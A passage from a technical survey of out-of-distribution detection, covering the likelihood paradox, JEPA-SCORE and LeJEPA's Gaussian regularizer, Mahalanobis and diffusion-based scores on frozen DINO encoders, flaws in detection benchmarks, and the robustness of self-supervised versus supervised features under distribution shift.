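Models that estimate density directly have a well-known failure called the likelihood paradox. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher density to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, as PixelCNN++ did in the CSI comparison. Yet the images Glow generates never look like house numbers.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, explain how both can be true. A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR image, has its highest density at the centre. Its samples lie at a distance of about √3,072, or 55, where the log density is lower by about 3,072/2 = 1,536. Samples almost never fall near the centre because the shell at distance 55 has vastly more volume. If the centre is a plain grey image, that image has the highest density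 but looks nothing like a typical sample.

The region where samples actually fall is the typical set. Formally, an input x belongs to it if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where H is the entropy, the average of −log p over the distribution, and ε is a small tolerance. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test for batches of images, which flags a batch if its average log density is either too low or too high. It succeeded in several cases where plain density had failed, but for the same pair of datasets the results differed greatly between generative models. A detector based on JEPA-SCORE could likewise flag unusually high scores as well as low ones.

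Other researchers attribute the paradox to the simplicity of the unfamiliar data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, show that a dataset's average log density is minus the sum of its entropy and its mismatch with the model. A varied dataset with entropy 10 and mismatch 1 averages −11, while a simple one with entropy 5 and mismatch 4 averages −9, even though it fits the model worse. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, point out that a region can have very high density but almost no probability if the data there vary along only a few dimensions. They detect unfamiliar inputs by combining the density with an estimate of the number of dimensions along which the data vary.

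Lu and colleagues found that JEPAs also tend to rank simple images higher. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by an I-JEPA encoder's stretching score and by simplicity, measured by how small each image's JPEG file was. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.58. DINOv2's ranking on CIFAR-10 hardly agreed with those of most other models, possibly because the tiny images had to be enlarged. On ImageNet, the rankings from DINOv2, I-JEPA and a diffusion model (a type of image generator) all correlated with simplicity, with values between 0.51 and 0.66.

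Training data may matter little to such rankings. When Lu and colleagues trained iGPT, an image generator, on a single, very complex image, it ranked CIFAR-10 test images in nearly the same order as the version trained on the full dataset, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Glow behaved similarly, but PixelCNN++ did not, with a correlation of 0.13. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with I-JEPA or DINOv2.

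Simplicity can't fully explain the scores JEPAs give, though. White digits on a black background are very simple images, yet they scored low under the encoders with the most pretraining data. Both influences probably contribute, and a detector would have to separate them.

### LeJEPA, which trains for a Gaussian directly

The density argument needs embeddings with a known distribution, which most JEPAs achieve only roughly and indirectly. In *LeJEPA* (November 2025), Balestriero and LeCun proposed training embeddings to follow an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. They chose it because it is the safest choice when the later task is unknown, not because it helps estimate density. They proved that uneven spread makes a linear probe less accurate on some possible task.

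LeJEPA enforces the Gaussian with a penalty called SIGReg, for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization. At each training step, SIGReg

1. draws random directions in the embedding space (1,024 is the recommended number),
2. projects every embedding in the batch onto each direction, which leaves one number per image,
3. measures how far these numbers are from a standard bell curve, and averages the result over directions.

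A theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies the projections: if a distribution looks like a standard Gaussian from every direction, it is one. For the third step, SIGReg uses the Epps–Pulley test,

EP = N ∫ |φ̂(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt, with φ̂(t) = (1/N) Σ_j exp(i t x_j)

Here x_1 to x_N are the projected numbers, and w(t) is a weight that fades for large t. φ̂(t) averages a wave of frequency t over the data, and for a standard bell curve it equals exp(−t²/2). If the network collapses and every x_j is 0, φ̂(1) is 1 instead of the bell curve's 0.61, so the penalty is large.

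The total loss is (1 − λ) times the distance between views plus λ times SIGReg, with a suggested default of λ = 0.05. LeJEPA needs no teacher, predictor or stop-gradient, and a large vision transformer trained this way reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe. If the test in the third step compared only the mean and standard deviation, LeJEPA would reduce to VICReg in the limit of many directions.

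A Gaussian target also has drawbacks. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* proves that, for a broad class of data, LeJEPA is guaranteed to recover the hidden factors up to a linear map only if those factors are Gaussian. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) shows that a target with the wrong geometry can distort the hidden space. The density argument still holds under such distortion, because it requires only that the embeddings' distribution is known.

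A more direct problem for JEPA-SCORE is that SIGReg may not achieve its target. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 embeddings that used only 48 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to lower the SIGReg loss. All passed as Gaussian, as did 90% of batches that used only 32 dimensions. Adding more projection directions didn't help, but using larger batches did.

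Embeddings from trained LeJEPA encoders also did not match the target, an isotropic Gaussian, because the two parts of the loss conflict. For each image, the first part is the embedding's squared length multiplied by the disagreement between the image's views. If two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and one embedding must have length 1 and the other length 2, this part totals 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 when the first image gets the longer embedding and 1.7 when the second does. Ambiguous images, whose views disagree more, therefore get shorter embeddings, much as in SimCLR, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian length is independent of direction.

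Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with a penalty that allows this dependence. With the new encoder, length alone separated ImageNet from galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans with AUROCs of 80% to 95%. They did not test JEPA-SCORE, so it's unclear how much the departure from a Gaussian distorts it.

### Tests on rare images and rare cells

JEPA-SCORE measures rarity relative to the encoder's pretraining data, which may differ from the data a user considers familiar. In *Beyond Generative Priors*, Park and Um (2026) used it with DINOv2 to steer an image generator towards rare images. They also found that 60% of the 25 lowest-scoring images in CIFAR-10 were birds and 24% were airplanes, with many showing ostriches or stealth aircraft. A detector with CIFAR-10 as its reference should accept these images, since they belong to that dataset. Computing the full Jacobian repeatedly took too much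 computation, so Park and Um approximated the score from about ten of the largest singular values.

In the most thorough test so far, Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026, *LeCellModel*) trained small LeJEPA networks on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They made views by hiding random genes and resampling the counts. They mixed immune cells stimulated by a signalling protein (IL-4 or IL-10) into a larger number of resting cells, trained without labels, and tested whether low JEPA-SCOREs identified the stimulated cells. The table compares JEPA-SCORE's AUROC with that of the best of seven standard anomaly scores, chosen separately for each entry. CD14 and CD16 monocytes are two kinds of white blood cell.

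| Stimulated cells | JEPA-SCORE, 1% stimulated | Best other score, 1% | JEPA-SCORE, 10% stimulated | Best other score, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL-10, CD16 monocytes | 83.5% | 86.3% | 83.2% | 75.1% |
| IL-10, CD14 monocytes | 74.9% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 64.2% |
| IL-4, CD14 monocytes | 90.6% | 91.2% | 84.5% | 79.8% |
| IL-4, CD16 monocytes (weak response) | 66.7% | 77.5% | 69.0% | 66.7% |

JEPA-SCORE trailed the best alternative in three of the four cases when stimulated cells were rarest, but led in all four at 10%. The other scores got worse as stimulated cells became common enough to look normal.

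Distance scores failed on the same embeddings. With 1% of CD16 monocytes stimulated by IL-10, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 27%, compared with 84% for JEPA-SCORE. Karin and colleagues explain that the rare cells occupy a small, compact region, which a distance score treats as dense. Replacing SIGReg with VICReg as the training objective lowered JEPA-SCORE's AUROC by about 3 points on the two IL-10 tests, and the same score computed from a standard gene-expression model was close to chance.

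In a separate dataset of heart cells, the average score of a cell type rose with its abundance (rank correlation 0.86). Karin and colleagues still treat the score as a relative measure within one cell type, because their data violate several assumptions of the theorem. The stimulated cells were also part of the training data, so that experiment tested whether the score detects rare inputs. They leave open how the score behaves for cells outside the training data.

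## Frozen DINO features and simple distance scores

Most of the detectors in the earlier sections train a network on the familiar data. A simpler approach is to download a large pretrained encoder, embed the familiar images without changing its weights, and measure how far a new image's embedding lies from theirs. JEPA-SCORE also works on downloaded encoders, but it needs their derivatives, whereas a distance score needs only their output.

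### The case for fine-tuning with labels

In 2021 the evidence favoured fine-tuning. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan started from a vision transformer pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories. They fine-tuned it to classify CIFAR-100 and scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, this gave an AUROC of 95.5%, or 96.2% for a hybrid network, compared with about 85% for the best earlier result. The researchers also tried an easier version of the task themselves, in which they only had to remember CIFAR-10's ten classes, and reached about 96%.

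Labels helped during pretraining as well. A DINO encoder pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned in the same way scored 88.8%. The supervised transformer scored about 93% when its fine-tuning was stopped early to match the DINO encoder's accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Fine-tuning also made it easier to learn from examples of unfamiliar images. Given one image from each CIFAR-10 class as an example of what to flag, the network reached 98.7% with fine-tuning and 88.7% without it. Detectors rarely have such examples in practice, and these came from the same dataset as the test images, which matters a great deal.

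### One Gaussian and one small diffusion model

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested whether newer encoders can be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs without labels or fine-tuning. They compared two detectors on 59 encoder-task pairs, 51 with images and 8 with text.

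The simpler detector uses SSD's score with a single cluster. It fits one Gaussian to the embeddings of all in-distribution inputs and scores a new input by its squared Mahalanobis distance from their mean. Unlike SSD, it uses a pretrained encoder and does not rescale the embeddings to unit length.

The other detector, ReSCOPED, can follow a more complicated shape. It trains a diffusion model with about 8 million parameters on the familiar embeddings. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and in doing so it estimates s(z), the gradient of the log density, which shows in which direction and how steeply the density rises at z. ReSCOPED combines this with the curvature of the log density:

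T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), where κ(z) = −Tr(∇s(z))

The trace Tr adds up the curvature over all dimensions. For inputs drawn from the density, the numerator and denominator have the same average. If the embeddings followed a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s(z) would be −z and κ would be d, so T would equal ‖z‖²/d. With d = 1,024, a typical embedding has length 32, which gives T = 1. Lengths of 16 and 64 give T = 0.25 and T = 4.

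ReSCOPED records T for the familiar data and flags inputs whose T is rare among those values, whether too low or too high. Like the batch test of Nalisnick and colleagues, it tests for membership of the typical set. In the Gaussian example, T is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by d, so ReSCOPED and the Mahalanobis detector can differ much only when the embeddings have a less regular shape than a Gaussian.

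ReSCOPED trains in about two minutes on one GPU. One setting, the noise level for evaluating the diffusion model, has to be chosen using out-of-distribution data. Barkley and colleagues chose it on one pair of datasets and kept it fixed for all the others.

### Results with DINO encoders

The main comparison uses nine image tasks. CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) each serve as the familiar data, paired with the other two and with CIFAR-100. Barkley and colleagues shrank all images to 32 × 32 pixels so that a detector could not separate datasets by resolution. The table gives AUROCs. ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L are small, base and large vision transformers.

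| Encoder | Mahalanobis, mean of nine tasks | ReSCOPED, mean of nine tasks | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B (2021) | 96.1% | 94.2% | 76.1% | 89.5% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 97.5% | 95.3% | 82.9% | 95.2% |
| DINOv3 ViT-S | 98.4% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 86.4% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 99.0% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 92.3% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.0% |
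| Supervised ViT-B | 97.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% | 86.9% |

(Barkley and colleagues print a mean of 98.9% for Mahalanobis distance on the supervised encoder, but the nine scores they list average 97.8%.)

The averages understate the differences between the encoders. With Mahalanobis distance, every DINO encoder scored at least 99.7% on seven of the nine tasks, so nearly all the variation comes from the two tasks in the last columns. On those two, larger DINOv3 encoders were better at rejecting CIFAR-100 but slightly worse at rejecting house numbers, and the base-sized DINOv2 beat the base-sized DINOv3 on CIFAR-100.

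The result that addresses the 2021 claim uses CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. ReSCOPED on the frozen DINOv3 ViT-L scored 94.3%, within 2 points of the best fine-tuned network. That network was smaller and had far less pretraining data, so fine-tuning may still help an encoder of a given size, but it is no longer necessary for a score in this range.

Barkley and colleagues also ran a harder test in which the familiar data was ImageNet-200, which contains 200 of ImageNet's classes. The unfamiliar images came from SSB-hard, a large set of classes similar to ImageNet's, and NINCO, whose makers checked each image by hand to confirm that it showed no ImageNet class.

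| DINOv3 encoder | Mahalanobis, SSB-hard | ReSCOPED, SSB-hard | Mahalanobis, NINCO | ReSCOPED, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 71.4% | 61.7% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| ViT-B | 79.5% | 82.9% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| ViT-L | 86.5% | 85.5% | 90.8% | 91.0% |

The average gap between the detectors shrank from 9.3 points for the smallest encoder to 0.5 for the largest. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the encoder improves. Their results support this well for these two detectors on DINOv3, though detection errors on these sets remain considerable even with the largest encoder.

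The results on text are more mixed. The detectors averaged a language model's internal embeddings over all the words of an input. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, Mahalanobis distance detected out-of-scope requests with an AUROC of 90.3% using Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The older model BERT scored 79.1% frozen and 82.1% with the best fine-tuning method. But on a set of film reviews mixed with other texts, frozen BERT scored 96.5%, Qwen3-4B 95.1%, and fine-tuned BERT 98.1%.

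### Why the same distance works on one encoder and fails on another

DINOv3 is one family of encoders trained in one way. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) compared many families and found that how well Mahalanobis scores worked varied widely between them. The familiar data were all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The main comparison covered twelve encoders, all fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. With the ordinary class-based distance, their FPR@95, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets, ranged from 25.3% to 45.7%. Accuracy did not predict the result, since encoders more than 10 points apart in accuracy often detected unfamiliar images about equally well.

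Part of the variation comes from directions in which all the images differ, whatever their class. The relative Mahalanobis distance tries to cancel these by subtracting the distance to the overall average from the distance to the nearest class:

relative distance = min_k MD_k(z) − MD_0(z)

MD_k is the squared distance to class k, and MD_0 is the label-free score that Barkley and colleagues used. Suppose one image has a squared distance of 40 from its nearest class and 35 from the overall average, and another has 30 and 10. By the ordinary score, the first image is less familiar. The relative score subtracts the second distance from the first, giving 5 and 20, so the second image is less familiar because it is much closer to the overall average than to any class. The relative score helped most with encoders that had not yet been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and with it some of them matched their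 fine-tuned versions.

Janiak and colleagues then looked for properties of the familiar embeddings that predict how well the distance will work. They chose the product of two numbers, and detection tended to be better when that product was lower.

One measure is the local dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data vary around a typical point. It is estimated from the distances to the 50 nearest neighbours, and the more similar these distances are, the higher the dimension. The 25th neighbour is about half as far away as the 50th if the data lie along a line, about 71% as far on a flat surface, and about 93% as far in ten dimensions.

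The other number measures how quickly the variance within a class falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. It is the absolute slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of the variances. A steep slope is a problem because the Mahalanobis distance divides by these variances. For example, suppose a class has variances of 1 and 0.01 in two directions, and an image is one unit from the class average. If 1% of its squared distance lies in the narrow direction, its score is 0.99/1 + 0.01/0.01 = 1.99. If 5% does, the score is 5.95. With variances of 1 and 0.5, the scores would be 1.01 and 1.05. A steep slope can therefore give very different scores to familiar images that differ only slightly, which makes it harder to set a threshold.

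Computing the slope requires class labels, so someone with only unlabelled images cannot use this predictor as it stands.

### Changing the length of the embeddings

An existing variant, Mahalanobis++, scales every embedding to length one before fitting the Gaussians, because differences in length can dominate the covariance matrix. Janiak and colleagues generalise it to

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

which keeps the direction and changes the length from ‖z‖ to ‖z‖^(1−β). With β = 0 nothing changes, and with β = 1 every embedding has length one. An embedding of length 9 gets length 3 at β = 0.5 and length 81 at β = −1. The best value differed widely between encoders and between unfamiliar datasets, and was sometimes negative.

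To choose β without unfamiliar images, they compute the product of local dimension and slope for β from −2 to 2 and pick the value at the curve's most pronounced turning point. The table shows the average FPR@95 over the twelve encoders, where lower is better.

| Score | Length unchanged | Length one | β chosen per encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |

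For comparison, nearest neighbours scored 40.1% and the classifier's highest probability scored 52.7%. Choosing β improved on scaling to length one by less than a point on average, and did worse on some encoders. The gain over leaving lengths unchanged was larger in a few cases, such as one CLIP encoder where the rate fell from 33.5% to 26.4%. All these differences are small compared with the 20-point spread between encoders.

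The selection rule is also hard to reconcile with the predictor. Across encoders, lower products mean better detection, but for many encoders the rule picks the β with the highest product. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern across encoders need not hold within one. The rule works fairly well in practice, but the product is not yet a full explanation.

### Detector rankings also depend on how the network was trained

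Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found a similar dependence in networks trained with labels. They trained convolutional networks in several ways, fine-tuned vision transformers, and sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance in CLIP's feature space. They then ranked the detectors statistically, treating those too close to separate as tied for best.

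With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between the top classes worked best on near out-of-distribution data, and scores based on the geometry of the features caught up as the data got further away. With fine-tuned transformers, the best scores mostly measured how much of an embedding falls outside the main directions of the in-distribution data.

The rankings followed a property called neural collapse, in which training with labels squeezes each class towards a single point and spaces the classes evenly. Unlike the collapse that contrastive learning has to avoid, it keeps the classes apart. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured it in eight ways and trained a simple model to recommend detectors from these measurements alone. When they fitted the model on one type of network and applied it to another, its recommendations cut the gap to the best possible detector by 55% to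 80%, compared with always using the strongest single detector.

Like Janiak and colleagues, they could predict good detection from the familiar data alone. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) adds evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to detection. It tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same ResNet-50, each trained with a different recipe. Average detection performance improved with accuracy up to a point and then declined.

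None of these results contradicts the finding that frozen DINOv3 features detect out-of-distribution inputs well. Barkley and colleagues used no labels and mostly small, easy test sets, while the other three studies used networks trained or fine-tuned with labels. The four studies agree that the encoder matters greatly, but they disagree on whether a good enough encoder makes the choice of score unimportant. Barkley and colleagues compared only two detectors, on encoders no larger than ViT-L. That test is too narrow to settle the question, and the answer was different on a harder benchmark with a larger DINOv3.

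### A benchmark made from ImageNet's own mistakes

Most test sets for ImageNet take their unfamiliar images from other collections, so a detector may react to differences in how the images were gathered. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, avoided this by taking unfamiliar images from the ImageNet validation set. A recent relabelling of all 50,000 validation images had left 2,597 unassigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each of these using reverse image search, descriptions from a language model, and examples of similar ImageNet classes, and a third joined them to discuss disagreements. They kept an image only if they could name its subject and that subject was not an ImageNet class.

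This left 655 images of 522 kinds of thing. One is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Of the other images, 962 did show an ImageNet class and 980 were too unclear to judge.

The benchmark is much harder than earlier ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on six fine-tuned classifiers and two frozen DINO encoders with linear probes, including a DINOv3 model with about 7 billion parameters. The best combination, relative Mahalanobis distance on that DINOv3 model's embeddings scaled to length one, still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images at the usual threshold. The fine-tuned classifier EVA02-L accepted 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO.

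The choice of score mattered a lot for the large DINOv3 model. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance accepted 93.0% of the unfamiliar images, barely better than the 95% expected from guessing, while the relative, length-one version accepted 64.4%. Their AUROCs were 70.8% and 80.6%. On the largest DINOv2 model, all four versions of the distance fell between 69.3% and 70.1%. A bigger encoder therefore does not guarantee that a plain distance will work, at least when the familiar data cover 1,000 classes and the unfamiliar images closely resemble them. These distances used class averages, so the experiment did not directly test Barkley and colleagues' label-free version.

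The images are unusually difficult by design, because people had already mistaken each one for an ImageNet class. The set is also small, but Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that this adds less than 4 points of uncertainty, far less than the gap to other benchmarks.

They also found that errors in older test sets had made detectors look worse than they are. Eleven popular sets contain images that show ImageNet classes, so a detector that rightly accepts them is marked wrong. On cleaned samples of these sets, the average FPR@95 of EVA02-L with its best detector fell from 22.6% to 12.2%.

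### What the encoder has already seen

In all these tests, "unfamiliar" means absent from a chosen reference set, but a pretrained encoder may have been trained on similar images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on internet-scale collections that almost certainly included many apples and bottles, which count as unfamiliar when CIFAR-10 is the reference. The supervised transformer used by Fort and colleagues was even trained on labels for many of the things it was later supposed to flag.

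Whether this overlap is a flaw depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to keep apples out of a system built for ten kinds of animals and vehicles benefits from an encoder pretrained on images of apples. The overlap is a problem when a high score is taken as evidence that the encoder can recognise things absent from its training data. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 can't show that for a web-trained encoder. Pretraining also seems to help much less on unusual distinctions, such as those in the one-class tests on SVHN's digits.

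Comparing encoders with different amounts of pretraining data doesn't isolate the effect either. The 2021 DINO model, trained on ImageNet alone, was worse than DINOv2 at rejecting CIFAR-100, but DINOv2 also has a better training recipe. A clean test would be to remove the unfamiliar classes from the pretraining data, retrain, and compare the scores. At the scale of DINOv3, that would take a lot of compute.

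A simpler mistake is to include a class from the training data in the unfamiliar test set. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found this in one near-OOD benchmark. The AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance, because the detector correctly scored images from that class as familiar. The AUROC rose to 91.1% once the class was removed. An AUROC far below chance may therefore mean that the two sets overlap.

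### Detectors that learn to recognise the test set

Some detectors train on examples of unfamiliar images and are usually tested on other images from the same dataset. This test shows that the detector has not memorised individual images, but it may still have learned to recognise that particular dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this matters by fitting each detector twice, once on half of an unfamiliar dataset and once on all the other unfamiliar datasets. They tested both versions on the remaining half of the first dataset.

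The experiments covered 11 ImageNet classifiers and 6 network designs trained on CIFAR-100, none of them a frozen DINO encoder. The baseline score needs no out-of-distribution data and combines the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Detector | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
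|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| 13 summary numbers | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Linear classifier on all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

The linear classifier appeared to gain almost 10 points on ImageNet, but the gain was only 2.5 points on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100 it appeared to gain nearly 14 points but actually did 6 points worse than the baseline.

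Their explanation is geometric. Imagine an arrow from the average familiar embedding to the average embedding of an unfamiliar dataset, with its length measured in units of the data's spread. A linear detector that has seen this dataset can look exactly along the arrow. One that has seen only other datasets looks along their average direction, at an angle θ to the arrow, and loses

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

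where ‖Δ‖ is the arrow's length. With a length of 2 and an angle of 60°, the separation falls from 2 to 1, which corresponds to a drop in AUROC from about 92% to 76%. Over 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

The loss was largest when the detector's inputs identified which classes an image was close to. If its unfamiliar training images were plants, such a detector might learn to treat anything near ImageNet's flower classes as suspicious, a rule that fails on photographs of rooms. To test this, Lee and Kang gave two detectors the same distances to the classes, sorted by size for one and listed by class for the other. With 13 inputs on ImageNet, the sorted version lost 2.3 points on a new dataset and the unsorted one lost 11.5.

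Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset caused essentially no inflation on either benchmark. ReSCOPED's noise level was chosen this way, and Barkley and colleagues' Mahalanobis score uses no unfamiliar data, so both results should be largely free of the problem. The 98.7% that Fort and colleagues reached with one example per unfamiliar class is more doubtful. Their examples came from the dataset they tested on, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would detect unfamiliar images from elsewhere.

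### Is distance the right thing to measure?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A distance score measures whether an input's features are far from those of the familiar data, but the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different source, and the answers can differ. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then gave it dogs. The dogs' features lay almost on top of the cats', because the task hadn't required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 53.7%.

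Li and colleagues split the errors of distance scores into two main types. The first occurs when the features do not separate familiar from unfamiliar images. To estimate these errors, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both kinds of image and counted its mistakes as errors that no score on those features could avoid. The second occurs when the features do contain the difference, but the distance also counts many irrelevant directions. Keeping only the most useful directions for a given unfamiliar dataset raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one dataset made detection of others worse, so nobody can choose them in advance.

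Larger encoders reduce the first kind of error only slowly. With ImageNet as the familiar data and ImageNet-OOD, a cleaned set of new classes, as the unfamiliar data, even the largest DINOv2 model left an unavoidable error of more than 5%, and the best ordinary detector had a considerably higher error.

Better models of the familiar data don't solve the problem either. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones come from the same curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data scores an input by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 85%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, scores larger numbers as less familiar and gets 92%, the best possible. The perfect model does worse because it flags numbers like −3, which are rare but almost certainly familiar. Li and colleagues saw something similar in real features.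 When they gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with one that treats all directions alike, detection improved even as the fit to the familiar data got worse. SSD had found the opposite on SimCLR's features, where dividing by the variance helped, so this too depends on the encoder.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* replies that its own case is different. Li and colleagues describe a limit that remains on clean benchmarks, whereas including a training class in the unfamiliar set is a mistake that a better protocol removes. The two can occur together, and a benchmark with this mistake can't measure the limit.

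Lee and Kang's results also bear on the argument, although they did not set out to answer it. Li and colleagues train their linear classifier on the same unfamiliar dataset they test it on, which gives it the advantage that inflated the fitted detectors' results. Most of the gap between the classifier and ordinary scores may therefore be out of reach for any detector that is given new kinds of input. This makes the gap a weaker measure of how much detectors could improve, but the gap still supports the underlying claim because it shows how much a detector depends on being trained on the kind of input it must detect.

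Fi-ImageNet-1k gives an example of this dependence. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight models that match images with text, using the names of other things as alternatives to the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the models accepted 77.8% of the unfamiliar images with no alternatives, 58.6% with names of close relatives of each class generated by a language model, and 13.8% with the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. The features could separate most of the images when the detector had the correct names, but a deployed detector would not have them.

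Li and colleagues conclude that detectors should try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different source. Adding an "anything else" class to a classifier is the natural way to do this, but in their tests it worked only when the class's training examples resembled the later unfamiliar inputs. The conference version, *Position* (2025), narrows the claim in its title to a criticism of supervised classifiers. The criticism applies only partly to self-supervised encoders, because their training encourages them to learn the difference between cats and dogs even when no label requires it, but irrelevant directions remain a problem.

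Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images can also make it worse at classification. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and again with added outliers on which it had to spread its probability evenly over the classes. The second network was better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered images of the ten known classes was more than 10% lower.

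## Self-supervised and supervised features compared under distribution shift

The detectors in the previous sections flag unfamiliar inputs, but users often want those inputs classified correctly, as with a photograph of a known animal in fog. A network that does well at one task may not do well at the other, as the outlier-trained network at the end of the previous section showed.

In 2022 several groups compared how well supervised and self-supervised features work under distribution shift. Self-supervised features mostly did better, with some important exceptions. The groups also showed that the classifier on top can matter as much as the features.

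### What a supervised network has no reason to learn

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, used MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In the training images, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a plane. In the shifted test images, digits and photographs are paired at random, and the task is to name the object in the photograph. A supervised network can get every training label right from the digit alone, so nothing in its training requires it to learn about the photograph. A self-supervised network trains without labels, on an objective that rewards representing the whole image.

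Shi and colleagues compared three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL), four autoencoders and ordinary supervised learning. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. The researchers then tested each trained network with a linear probe, a single layer they call the head.

The head can cause failures of its own. If it trains on images in which digit and photograph always agree, it may rely on the digit even when the features describe the photograph well. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a second head on a small set of labelled images from the shifted data. This lets them split the fall in accuracy into two parts:

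fall in accuracy = [acc_ID(ID head) − acc_OOD(OOD head)] + [acc_OOD(OOD head) − acc_OOD(ID head)]

Here acc_ID and acc_OOD are the accuracies on familiar and shifted test images, and the name in parentheses is the data used to train the head. The first bracket, shift sensitivity, measures the accuracy lost because the features are weak, and the second, linear head bias, measures the accuracy lost because the head is badly trained.

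They also used CdSprites, a set of simple coloured shapes. In training, each of three shapes always appears in one colour, and in the shifted data the colours are random. The table gives accuracy on the shifted data for the harder property, which is the photograph in the first dataset and the shape in CdSprites.

| Training | Photograph, ID head | Photograph, OOD head | Shape, ID head | Shape, OOD head |
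|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised (average) | 51.3% | 86.1% | 33.4% | 82.7% |
| Autoencoders (average) | 50.6% | 79.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% |
| Supervised | 50.7% | 51.5% | 33.3% | 44.0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

With the ordinary head, every kind of network performed at chance, so self-supervision alone did not make the classifier robust. However, the self-supervised features still contained information that a better-trained head could use, while the supervised features had lost nearly all information about the photograph. Among the self-supervised methods, BYOL reached 91.1% on shapes, SimCLR 87.8% and SimSiam 69.2%.

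These datasets are extreme, because the easy property predicts the label perfectly. When Shi and colleagues weakened the link between colour and shape, supervised and self-supervised networks did about equally well. The OOD head also needs labelled examples of the shifted data, which many users don't have. Its accuracy shows what the features make possible, but a user with only unshifted data may get much lower accuracy.

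### Tissue from new hospitals, satellite images from new places

Shi and colleagues also used two realistic datasets. Camelyon17 contains tissue scans from several hospitals, and the classifier has to recognise breast cancer in scans from a new hospital. FMoW contains satellite images from five continents, and the classifier has to name the type of building or land use. For FMoW they report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of images where the model does worst.

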